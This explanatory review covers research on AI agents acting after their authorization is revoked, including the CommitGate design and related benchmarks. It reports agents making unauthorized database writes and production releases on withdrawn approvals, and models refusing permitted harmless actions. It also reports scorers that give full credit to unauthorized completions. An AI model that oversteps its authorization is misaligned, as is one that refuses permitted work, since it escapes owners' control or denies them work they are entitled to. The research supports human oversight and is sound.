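Before testing the models, Santos-Grueiro looked for failures in products people already use and collected 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws that the vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and four concern the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something lasting that went beyond what a person or a policy had allowed.

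In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval had never covered what ran. Sometimes the approval screen left out part of a command, so the user approved a command they hadn't fully seen. Sometimes the product recorded the approval too broadly, so that, for example, permission to run a command in one folder or on one machine also let it run elsewhere.

In the other five, the approval fitted at first and then survived a change:

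- Someone rewrote a script after its approval.
- Someone edited the command behind an approved tool connection.
- A changed setting made an approved command name refer to a different program.
- A link in an approved location came to point somewhere else.
- An administrator tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

Vendors labelled four of these five as time-of-check to time-of-use failures, and none of the other 12. The approval still stood in those 12, so rechecking it would not have prevented them. The product also has to compare the exact action with what the person approved.

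None of the 17 is a plain case of an approver changing their mind. The nearest example Santos-Grueiro gives is from Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. One version of a Jenkins component would rerun a script even after someone had revoked its approval.

The advisories show that such failures happen in real products but not how often. OpenClaw may dominate the list because it has more flaws or because its developers publish more advisories. Santos-Grueiro also did the sorting himself and left out four ambiguous advisories. A language model independently applying his rules agreed with 18 of his 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

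### Full marks for an unauthorized change

In τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that could end and a tool for checking its status. He kept the permission outside the shop's database and left the official scorer unchanged.

In one condition, the permission ended just before the agent's first change to the database. GPT-5.6, Fable 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 each completed all three tasks, and Qwen2.5 completed one. These 13 runs all made changes without permission, and the scorer gave them full credit because it only compares the database with the expected result.

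In another condition, the permission ended when the agent checked its status, and the result showed that it had ended. Qwen2.5 never checked. The other four models checked and correctly left the database unchanged in all 12 of their runs, but the scorer counted those runs as failures.

The 13 unauthorized changes don't count against the models, since the withdrawal came too late for them to notice, but the changes reveal a weakness in the scoring. The original τ-bench has no permissions that can end, so its scorer didn't need to check whether permission had ended. A developer who added withdrawals but kept the same scorer would end up preferring agents that continue after a withdrawal over agents that stop.

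In a larger benchmark, completing a task was also a poor indicator of whether an agent had stayed within its permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions. Over 6,864 runs with four models, agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of all runs and 19.1% of those that completed the task. More reasoning made little difference, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

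One of the 14 kinds of pressure in these tasks is an expired instruction that remains in the agent's memory. The others include vague requests and malicious messages, so the overall rate measures overstepping in general, not just acting on outdated permission.

Ding and colleagues point out that STALE, a benchmark for outdated memory, tests whether an agent knows that a value is outdated, but not whether it refrains from acting on that value. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a test that would cover this for permissions. In the test, a user revokes the right to disclose some information while the agent's email is already on its way to the mail service. The system passes only if nothing takes effect after the revocation, and the test also reports how long the revocation took to work.

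### Silent changes, notices and a status tool

Santos-Grueiro's main experiment used 18 invented tasks in which an agent read some records, prepared a change and wrote it to a service. The prompt told the agent that it could make the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which someone had given it, still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Each task had two such changes, so there were 36 runs per model for each of three conditions:

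- **Silent:** the agent received no message about the change.
- **Notice:** the result of the preparation step included a factual notice of the change.
- **Status tool:** no message came, but the agent could look up the current status at any time.

The service in these runs didn't check the approval itself. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the tool after the change |
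|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole experiment, under a category that also catches harmless security work. The filter refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable 5's figures come from a different mix of tasks. Refusals were about as common in runs where nothing changed, which suggests they weren't a reaction to the withdrawals.

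In 22 of the 36 cases, the silent change was that the owner withdrew the approval itself or cancelled the agent's part of the work. Unlike in Ren and Zhang's StaleWorld, nothing the agent could read showed this change. GPT-5.6 finished 17 of these 22 tasks and Sonnet 5.5 finished 21. Any completion was unauthorized by definition, so these high counts measure only how often each agent finished and do not show a fault in either model.

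A model's stated confidence is no substitute for this missing information. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models propose operations on computer systems whose true state could differ from what they were shown. Some changes were harmless, but others, such as a revoked approval, made the operation unsafe. Carrying out every proposal directly would have been unsafe in up to 41.7% of decisions. The models' stated confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did little better.

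### Fourteen changes the agent could have found

The other 14 silent changes in Santos-Grueiro's experiment are more informative about the models. In these, the owner changed something the agent could check with its ordinary tools, such as the version of a record or whether an earlier step was ready. The agent knew that its permission depended on such conditions.

| Model | Unauthorized completions after a change that reading would have revealed |
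|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 |

Every model therefore relied on an old reading more than half the time. With 14 cases and one run of each, the differences between the three strongest models are not meaningful, and the percentages shouldn't be taken as failure rates for real work. But it would be hard to explain these results by saying the agent had no way to know.

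Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, found similar behaviour when facts changed during a task. In their clinic test, an agent saw a session's location on a booking site, and the location changed before the agent confirmed a booking. The agent could open the page with the correct location at any time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation step gave no extra information, and in only 2 of 16 with a reminder to check and a link to the record. When the confirmation step displayed the current location, Opus 5 succeeded in 15 of 16.

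In a second test, on insurance claims, the reimbursement limit changed before the agent approved the amount. Opus 5 rechecked the policy without prompting and succeeded in all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten without help and nine of ten when the approval step displayed the current policy, though that gain was not significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Opus 5 rechecked in this workflow but mostly didn't in the other, so developers can't assume that a model that rechecks in one application will do so in another.

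### Notices work better than waiting for the model to ask

In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, a notice almost eliminated unauthorized completions for the three strongest models. To make sure the notice was the cause, he compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change. In these pairs, unauthorized completions fell from 29 of 34 to 0 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 17 of 20 to 0 for GPT-5.6. They also fell for the weaker models, from 32 of 32 to 8 for Gemma 4 and from 14 of 22 to 3 for Qwen2.5. The fall was statistically significant for every model.

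In 12 of its 15 remaining failures, Qwen2.5 sent the write together with the preparation request, so it had already acted when the notice arrived. A notice helps only if the agent pauses between preparing an action and carrying it out.

Stopping wasn't always the best response to a notice. In the 14 cases where a condition had changed but the approval was still in place, the agent could still finish the task legitimately, for example by renewing an outdated condition. After a notice, GPT-5.6 finished legitimately in 11 of these cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 8. Sonnet 5.5 made no unauthorized change, but it left six tasks unfinished that it could have completed with permission.

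The status tool gave agents access to the same information as the notice, but most of them didn't use it enough. GPT-5.6 checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22. The two models did about equally well with a notice, so the difference comes from how often they checked rather than how they responded to what they found. A developer who gives an agent a status tool should also measure how often the agent uses it, or have the software check the status automatically.

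Asking the user seems to help too, though the evidence is weaker. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not be the cause, since a model that is being careful may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked the user something and overstepped, the first question came too late, after the first unauthorized action.

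*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent approval requests tire users, who then tell the software to remember their approval for a wide range of actions. Notices avoid this problem because they go out only when something changes.

Each run in Santos-Grueiro's experiment contained a single change, which is probably the easiest case for a notice. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models with several updates to the same item. The models often returned an old value even though their context contained the whole history, but they had little trouble with equally long texts without updates. An agent might therefore do worse with an approval that someone withdraws, restores and withdraws again. It would be safer for each notice to give the complete current status, and for the software to remove earlier notices from the agent's context.

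### Losing the history of a permission

A long-running agent may also lose the information it needs to understand a revocation notice. Suppose an agent has scheduled a data export, and the organization then revokes its manager's permission. The export must not go ahead if the agent's right to export data came only from that manager, but it may go ahead if the organization had also given the agent that right directly. The agent's permissions before the revocation are the same in both cases, so it can't tell which case applies from those permissions alone. It also needs to know who granted them.

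Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of permission histories in *ResidualAuth*. Within each pair, everyone had the same permissions before the same revocation, but the correct answer afterwards was "allow" for one history and "deny" for the other. A model passed a pair only if it got both right.

| Model | What it received | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Full history | 30 of 32 |
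| GPT-5.6 | Short summary | 0 of 32 |
| Four open-weight models | Short summary | 0 to 2 of 16 |
| The same four | Short summary and a trusted "allow" or "deny" | 15 or 16 of 16 |

GPT-5.6 couldn't have passed any pair with the summaries, because the two summaries in each pair were identical. It failed because it lacked information rather than because it used poor judgment. The near-perfect scores in the last row show only that the models can follow a correct answer when they get one, but an agent that can query the approval system needs only that ability.

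Letting the model decide what to remember didn't solve the problem. In a further test, Choi and colleagues had two of the open-weight models update their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 passed 57 of 96 pairs, and Gemma 4 passed 61. With an exact record of the permissions, which would have fitted in the same space, Qwen3.6 passed 94 and Gemma 4 passed 88. An agent that works for weeks should therefore get its permissions from the system that grants them, not from its own notes or a compacted conversation.

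### A correct bug fix without permission to release it

Santos-Grueiro also tested withdrawal during software development. Agents running on OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, had to fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library. They edited the code, ran tests and published the result. A release service held separate approvals for production (the version users receive) and staging (where developers try out a release). The instructions included a command for checking the status and a rule to publish to staging if the agent lost approval for production.

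In each condition, each model made four runs, two on each bug. The table shows where the 12 runs by GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 ended.

| What happened to the approval | What the release service checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Code and approval | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn silently after the agent had read it | Code only | 12 published to production without permission |
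| Withdrawn silently after the agent had read it | Code and approval | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn visibly | Code and approval | 12 published to staging |

All 12 unauthorized releases contained a working fix that passed the tests, so a benchmark that scored only the code would have given them full marks, as the τ-bench scorer did with the customers' accounts.

The agents were not told of these withdrawals, but they could have discovered them by running the status command. In the 12 runs where the service also checked the approval, no agent ran the command before first trying to publish, not even GPT-5.6, which had used the status tool in nearly every run of the service experiment. Whether GPT-5.6 checks evidently depends on the setting.

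After the service refused them, the agents didn't keep retrying until something worked. They mostly took the permitted alternative, which had been given in their instructions. In the service experiment, Santos-Grueiro also ran the tasks with a service that refused unauthorized writes, and agents were less reliable at finding a permitted way forward. Of 42 runs in which one existed, GPT-5.6 found it in 30 and Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

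Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 failed to publish anything in 30 of their 32 coding runs, mostly because they ran out of steps. They made no unauthorized releases, but this doesn't show that they would stop when approval is withdrawn, since they usually failed to publish even when the approval was valid.

### Refusing harmless actions

An agent that always refuses never acts on a withdrawn approval, so a test also has to include actions that are still allowed. Santos-Grueiro did this in a simpler experiment with 54 invented tasks. Each task ran once unchanged and four times with a change that invalidated something the action needed. Just before deciding, the model saw the result of a validity check, which flagged 215 of the 216 changed cases. The model had to choose between "safe_commit" and "abort" and could not check anything itself.

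| Model | Flagged actions carried out | Harmless actions not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 32 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 7 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 29 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 0 of 54 |

GPT-5.6 refused nearly all flagged actions, but it also refused every harmless one, so the flag barely affected its decisions. A program that always answered "abort" would have done slightly better. Fable 5 again has fewer cases because of its provider's refusals, but among the cases it answered, it distinguished flagged from harmless actions best. Qwen2.5 went ahead almost regardless of the flag. It finished the task in 262 of 270 runs but had permission in only 55.

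The reason GPT-5.6 gave for refusing was that it needed to check the records again, which the experiment didn't allow. In the service experiment, where it could check, it completed all 72 runs in which nothing had changed. Its refusals therefore seem to come from the lack of that option rather than a general tendency not to act. The label "safe_commit" may also have led models to refuse, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges.

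Other models struggle with permitted actions even when they have more context. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 135 pairs of requests, one authorized and one unauthorized in each pair. The agents also had labels showing where each piece of text came from and a list of what the user was allowed to do. The models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests on average, and handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. A perfect filter that blocked every unauthorized call raised the share of pairs handled correctly only to 63%, because a filter can't make a model complete permitted actions.

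## Commit-time authorization: checking permission when an action takes effect

In the coding runs, the release service blocked publications whose approval had been withdrawn because it checked the approval in the same step in which it published. Any earlier check leaves the time-of-check to time-of-use gap described in the first section. Checking again just before sending the request narrows the gap, but permission can still be revoked before the action takes effect. A revocation notice may also reach the agent after it has sent the request. Only the service that makes the change can close the gap, by ensuring that nothing relevant changes between its check and the commit.

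### Five conditions that must hold together

Santos-Grueiro turned this into a rule called commit-time authorization. An action may take effect only if at least one complete justification for it holds at that moment. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | For Monday's deployment |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The manager's approval hasn't expired, and she hasn't revoked it |
| Current premises | Version 7 is still the latest version |
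| Finished dependencies | The tests have passed |
| A match to the exact action | The approval names this program file and this destination |
| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the job that is making the request |

Each part is a signed statement from whoever is responsible for that fact. A policy lists the parts that an action needs. Every policy must include the grant and the match, and its author chooses the others. Version 7 was built for a sale, but the end of that sale would matter only if the author had listed it as a premise.

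Let σ be the state of the world at commit, c the exact action, and J one justification. With ∧ for "and", the condition is:

Valid(σ, c, J) = live(σ, J) ∧ current(σ, J) ∧ ready(σ, J) ∧ match(c, J) ∧ eligible(σ, J)

If the agent presents a set 𝒞 of justifications, the action may take effect only if:

there is a J in 𝒞 for which Valid(σ, c, J) is true

An action needs only one valid justification. If two managers approved the deployment and one withdraws, the other's approval still supports the deployment, provided that the remaining approval is complete.

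Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, first searches the justifications and provisionally picks a complete one. The service that owns the resource then repeats the selection while holding a lock on its records, and makes the change before releasing the lock. A revocation therefore comes either before this second check, which then fails, or after the change.

### Two approvals that don't add up to one

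This condition requires a single justification in which every part holds, which is stricter than letting different parts hold in different justifications. Santos-Grueiro shows the difference with a ticket, a record in a system for tracking work. One person gave approval 3 for a change when the ticket was at version 7. After the ticket moved to version 8, someone gave approval 4 and then revoked it.

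| | Grant | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | Ticket is at version 7: outdated |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | Ticket is at version 8: current |

A program that goes down a checklist checks for a live grant and finds approval 3, then checks for a current premise and finds the one that came with approval 4. The grant and the premise are both genuine and current, so the program makes the change. But the only approval for version 8 no longer exists, and whoever gave approval 3 never saw that version.

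CommitGate prevents such pooling by giving each justification an identifier, which the signer of each part includes in the signature. It rejects any justification whose parts have different identifiers. If approval 4 were still live, CommitGate would reject the mixture but accept approval 4 with its own premise, so the rule wouldn't block a change that someone had approved. The protection depends on signers combining the right parts under a unique identifier, because an approval system that reused an identifier, or attached a version 8 premise to approval 3, would produce a justification that looks valid.

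Pooling appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and in none of his 17 security advisories. It still seems a plausible mistake for a long-running agent, because it collects evidence from several approvals over days and may submit it all together.

### Google's "new enemy" problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem in Google's permission system. The system, also called Zanzibar, stores the lists of who may see or edit items in services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. It keeps copies of these lists in data centres around the world, and a copy can lag behind the latest change.

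Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's permission list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the data centre nearest Bob still has the old list when he opens the document, he can read what Charlie added. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. As with approval 3, the system applies a permission from an earlier state to later content.

Always using the latest list would solve the problem, but it would require slow messages between distant data centres for every check. Zanzibar instead works as follows:

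1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar uses the latest list for this check.
2. Zanzibar returns a token that contains the time of the check, and the application stores the token with the text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token along with its question.
4. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the list that is at least as recent as the token. Every such copy includes Bob's removal.

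For text that hasn't changed, Zanzibar can use a slightly older list, so Bob might briefly still see text he could see before. Google accepted this in return for speed. Zanzibar answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

The token keeps new content from people who lost access before it was saved, but it doesn't provide commit-time authorization for the edit. The application can run the check in step 1 and save the edit in separate transactions. If Alice removed Charlie's editing rights between the check and the save, the application could still save his text.

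### When another service holds the approval

A lock works if one service holds both the approval and the resource. Often the approval system and the release service are separate, and the release service can't lock the approval system's records. It could query the approval system just before deploying, but the manager might revoke the approval while the answer is on its way.

Santos-Grueiro bridges the two with a reservation:

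1. The approval service checks the whole justification.
2. It issues a signed reservation that names the exact action, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The agent takes the reservation to the release service.
4. In one indivisible step, the release service checks the reservation and the version, records the number as used, and makes the change.

A revocation after step 2 doesn't reach the release service, so the reservation stays usable until it expires. Clock errors can extend this period slightly. Suppose a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it sets the expiry time ε too late. If the release service's clock is slow by ε, it accepts the reservation for another ε. The agent can therefore use the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after the approval service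 issued it. For a one-second reservation and clocks within five milliseconds of the true time, that is 1.01 seconds.

The manager can still revoke at any time, unlike the owner of a file under Gray and Cheriton's leases, who has to wait. But until every outstanding reservation has expired, she can't be sure that the deployment won't happen. Stopping it at once would require either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a joint commit by both services, and both options would again depend on a message getting through.

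The single-use number matters as much as the expiry time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that if only time limits a stale permission, the possible damage grows with the agent's speed. An agent that acts 50 times a second can take 50 unauthorised actions for each second the permission is stale. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Each reservation allows one action, however fast the agent is.

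Commit-time authorization doesn't use up the original approval. If a user approves one purchase and two agents each present that approval, both could succeed unless the policy makes the approval single-use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the system reserve part of the permitted quantity before each purchase. The system has to check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one step, or both agents could claim the last item.

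### What weaker checks missed

Santos-Grueiro compared several kinds of check on a ticket service whose approvals were held by another service. In every case the ticket stayed at version 7, and only the approval changed.

| Check | Approval ended before the last check | Approval ended after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
| The ticket service checks the ticket's version | Applied | Applied |
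| The agent's software rechecks both services before writing | Refused | Applied |
| The software prepares the write, then rechecks both without a lock | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

The version check missed both changes because a revocation does not alter the ticket. Rechecking both services caught only approvals that had already ended. All five methods allowed the change when the approval was valid and when a new approval had replaced the old one.

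The table summarises 300 runs with five models, but the models only copied a request that the software had prepared, so the outcome depended on the check, not the model. In these runs, the approval always ended before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation after a reservation was issued only with simulated clock ticks. The approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, valid until tick 12, and the approval's owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13, as designed.

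In a separate test, one service held everything needed for the check. A recheck of the resource let through nine of 12 unauthorised changes, while a full check under the service's own lock stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorised ones. Putting CommitGate in front of the locked check stopped no additional changes, so a service that can check everything under its own lock doesn't need CommitGate for safety. CommitGate did report which piece of evidence was missing in three cases, which would help a developer or an agent fix the problem.

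### Approvals in LangChain

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent before a tool call and ask a person for approval. It shows the person the state of the resource at the time of the request. When the approval arrives, perhaps much later, LangChain runs the call without checking whether anything has changed.

In 12 scripted cases, LangChain without added checks applied 14 changes to tickets, eight without valid approval. Santos-Grueiro then added one check before the tool ran and another inside the ticket service's write. The first check refused six attempts and the second refused three, one of them because someone had withdrawn the approval after the first check. Every change with a current approval for that exact action went through, including one that a reviewer had edited.

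He also let five models choose their own tool calls. They attempted 131 changes, and the checks allowed all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. In a matched comparison where a ticket changed while the agent was waiting for approval, LangChain applied all 28 outdated changes without the added checks and none with them.

One failure occurred without any outside change. All five models asked for two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. Making the first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. Without the added checks, LangChain still applied the second change. The checks refused it, which is debatable because a person who approves two changes side by side probably wants both.

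Sixteen other refusals across the five models seem unnecessary. They happened because the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. In a further test on three systems, approvals tied only to the facts relevant to the action survived all nine harmless changes, while approvals tied to a counter for the whole service survived none. Both versions refused all six unauthorised actions. The comparison of whole-state and selective checks in the first section showed the same trade-off, and here too someone had to decide in advance which facts were relevant.

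Other agent software covers parts of the problem. According to Santos-Grueiro, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ties a decision to the call and its arguments, and looks that decision up when the call runs. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file. OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms.

The service and the scoring program apply the same declared policy, so these tests can show that the checks enforce the policy but not that the policy contains the right conditions. When Santos-Grueiro made CommitGate's source of current information falsely report that outdated evidence was current, CommitGate's provisional check passed in all three systems he tried.

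### Delay and contention

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 47 to 57 milliseconds from start to finish. But that is relative to a simpler program that used the same reservations, so it measures only the time added by CommitGate's evidence format. The reservations took longer. In one desktop run with the simpler program, issuing a reservation took a median of 26 milliseconds, and using it to make the change took 29. Moving the services onto separate cloud machines added two to three milliseconds. Most agents spend far longer than that waiting for a language model.

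Many simultaneous requests cause more trouble. The table shows the share of changes that succeeded with CommitGate when 16 workers made requests at once, for three reservation lifetimes.

| Setup | 100 ms | 1 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, different targets | 0.13% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Desktop, same target | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Cloud, different targets | 95.5–96.8% | 100% | not measured |
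| Cloud, same target | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

On the desktop, all the workers shared one client program, which took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass on a reservation. Reservations that lasted 100 milliseconds had nearly always expired by then. In the cloud, each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and most reservations arrived before they expired. A short lifetime limits the damage from a late revocation, but the lifetime has to be longer than the client's delays.

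A longer lifetime doesn't help workers that want to change the same record. The 6.25% is one success in 16, because the first change produces a new version and the other 15 reservations still refer to the old one. No unauthorised change got through, but 15 workers had to start again. If a person must approve each new version, a team of agents working on one shared file could generate many requests, so it would be better to let them take turns or tie approvals to smaller parts of the file.

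### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The central theorem covers any sequence of revocations, version changes and cancellations. It establishes that each change the service made had a valid justification at the moment it took effect. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every protected change goes through the service that performs the check.
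- The check and the change happen in one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every condition that matters.

The limit of τ + 2ε also assumes a known bound on clock errors. The protection against pooled evidence assumes honest signers, unique identifiers and unforgeable signatures.

Counterexamples in the same Lean model show that the first three assumptions are necessary. If the service relies on an earlier check, permission can be revoked between the check and the action. If a program can write to the database directly, its writes bypass the check. If the policy omits a condition, the service can follow the policy and still make a forbidden change.

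Santos-Grueiro's proofs cover a mathematical model, and he didn't prove that his Python programs match it. The model also leaves out crashes, changes to the policy, and how long a service must keep used reservation numbers. If a service lost those numbers in a crash, an agent might be able to use a reservation twice. His two prototypes with separate services don't meet the honest-signer assumption, so the guarantee against pooling doesn't apply to them.

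### Older and rival designs

The idea that permission can end during use is much older than AI agents. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extended access control in two relevant ways. With continuity, the system keeps checking permission during access and can cut the access off. With mutability, using a right can change the facts that the right depends on, as each call reduces a prepaid phone balance. The paired LangChain changes are an example, since the first used up the version that both relied on. Usage control suits long-lasting access, such as an agent reading from a database for hours. Commit-time authorization makes one decision for one change, so it cannot stop an action halfway.

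In *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (2008), Krishnan, Niu and colleagues assumed that a distributed system will inevitably make some decisions on stale information. They defined four properties of different strengths that limit the resulting unsafe decisions. Santos-Grueiro compares his reservations to a weak form of these properties, because the reservations limit how old an approval can be but don't require it to be current.

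Several designs from 2026 address agents directly. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a user grants a lease that covers certain resources and types of effect, and a single live lease must cover each action. The lease also lists the changes to the agent that don't invalidate it. An agent that gains a new tool, or moves from testing a program to deploying it, may therefore have to ask for permission again even though nobody has revoked anything. Commit-time authorization would consider such changes only if the policy listed them. But a lease to update one program doesn't distinguish version 7 from version 8, since both are the same type of effect on the same resource. Zhang and Zhang proved limits on what an agent can do under a lease but reported no measurements.

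*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines how a request can change as it passes through several programs. One program might turn "pay merchant 9" into an attacker's account number and sign the result correctly. CONTINUITY requires signed evidence for each such change, and the final service checks again for revocation before it acts. In 2,560 simulated attacks it allowed no harmful effect, and it completed all 700 harmless tasks. The median time was about 7 milliseconds. Zheng and Yang wrote both the system and the test, and they describe the results as a check that the system follows its rules, not an estimate of real-world risk.

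*AID-Guard* (2026) requires the user's approval to be active when the software submits a request to the outside service. Revoking approval before submission stops the request, but revoking it afterward doesn't recall the request.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes BSC-R, which issues a single-use code tied to both the exact action and the permissions behind it, and compares them with the current state at commit. Shu tested it on 10,302 proposed actions after simulated changes had made 4,403 of them invalid. Checking only the action let 60.5% of the invalid ones through, and checking only the permissions and related state let 39.0% through. Checking both stopped every invalid action without blocking any valid ones. An earlier version refused some valid actions because the approval system had replaced a permission record with an equivalent one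 under a new number.

Santos-Grueiro compared how these designs treat particular cases:

| Case | Zhang and Zhang | Zheng and Yang | *AID-Guard* | Shu | Santos-Grueiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval revoked, resource unchanged | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Approval revoked after an earlier check | Not stated | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Approval live, but a premise has changed | Not stated | Accepted | Refused | Not stated | Refused |
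| Evidence pooled from two approvals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Refused |
| One approval revoked, another still complete | Accepted | Accepted | Not stated | Not stated | Accepted |
| Approval revoked during a reservation or permit | Not stated | Refused | Not stated | Not stated | Accepted until expiry |

The rows are the cases his design was built to handle, and CONTINUITY is the only rival he ran. The entries for the other rivals come from their papers, so "not stated" doesn't mean that a design would fail. Shu's test included changes to the state of an action's target, so BSC-R may deserve more credit in the third row. CONTINUITY does better than commit-time authorization in the last row because its final service can check the revocation record. It does worse in the third row, where it acted on a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8.

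### The criticism in BSC-R and the reply

Shu describes commit-time authorization as testing "freshness alone", whereas BSC-R tests several kinds of change at once. His reimplementation of it, which he calls "CommitGuard-faithful", allowed invalid effects in 44.5% of the 2,560 CONTINUITY attacks, compared with 25% for BSC-R and none for CONTINUITY. It also mishandled every repeated-request test and all 200 ambiguous requests that it should have held back.

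Santos-Grueiro replied in the November version of his paper that a third party had written the reimplementation, with a different policy and a different final service. He added that the attacks also test things that policy didn't cover, such as where data came from and whether a program altered it properly.

The reply is convincing about the 44.5%, which is not a measurement of CommitGate. "Freshness alone" doesn't describe the November version either, since that version requires a match to the exact action and a complete justification. Shu was writing in September, when only the July version was out. CONTINUITY's perfect score is also to be expected, since its own developers wrote the test.

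But the result does show how much the protection depends on the policy. BSC-R stopped every invalid effect in the categories it was designed to check, yet it failed to stop a quarter of the attacks because those attacks depended on facts it didn't check. Shu draws this conclusion about his system, and it agrees with Santos-Grueiro's counterexample of the incomplete policy.

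## Delegated and queued work: ending authority that an agent has passed on

Commit-time authorization determines whether one action may take effect at one service. But by the time someone withdraws a permission, a long-running agent may already have spread work across several services, and some of that work can continue without the agent.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) opens with an agent that has made a reservation with an outside provider and queued a message telling a remote worker to complete it. Suppose the reservation is for ten hotel rooms and the agent is acting for Dana, who now withdraws her permission. Her company's software cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the agent's token, and confirms that the agent's process has exited. But the message was already in the queue, so the worker reads it and books the rooms.

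| Observation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation succeeded | The service running the task accepted the request or tried to act on it | Whether the underlying work, its subtasks or messages already sent can still take effect |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, cached permissions, and work that a service has already accepted |
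| The process has exited | That one process has ended | Remote tasks, other credentials, scheduled jobs and queued messages |

None of these observations covers the message in the queue, so having all three proves no more about the hotel rooms than having one.

### Cancellation is a request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate rules for cancelling single requests and long-running tasks. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), the agent's software cancels a single request by sending a notice or, over HTTP, by closing the connection. The server should then stop and send no response, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. The agent's software should ignore any response that arrives afterwards, even though it might be the only sign that the work went through.

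Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has handled long jobs through an extension described in *Tasks*. The server returns a task ID, which the agent's software can use to check on the job or request its cancellation. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be listed as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The agent's software may delete its record of the task as soon as it has requested cancellation. For anything important, it should keep the ID and continue checking, because without the ID it can't find out how the task ended.

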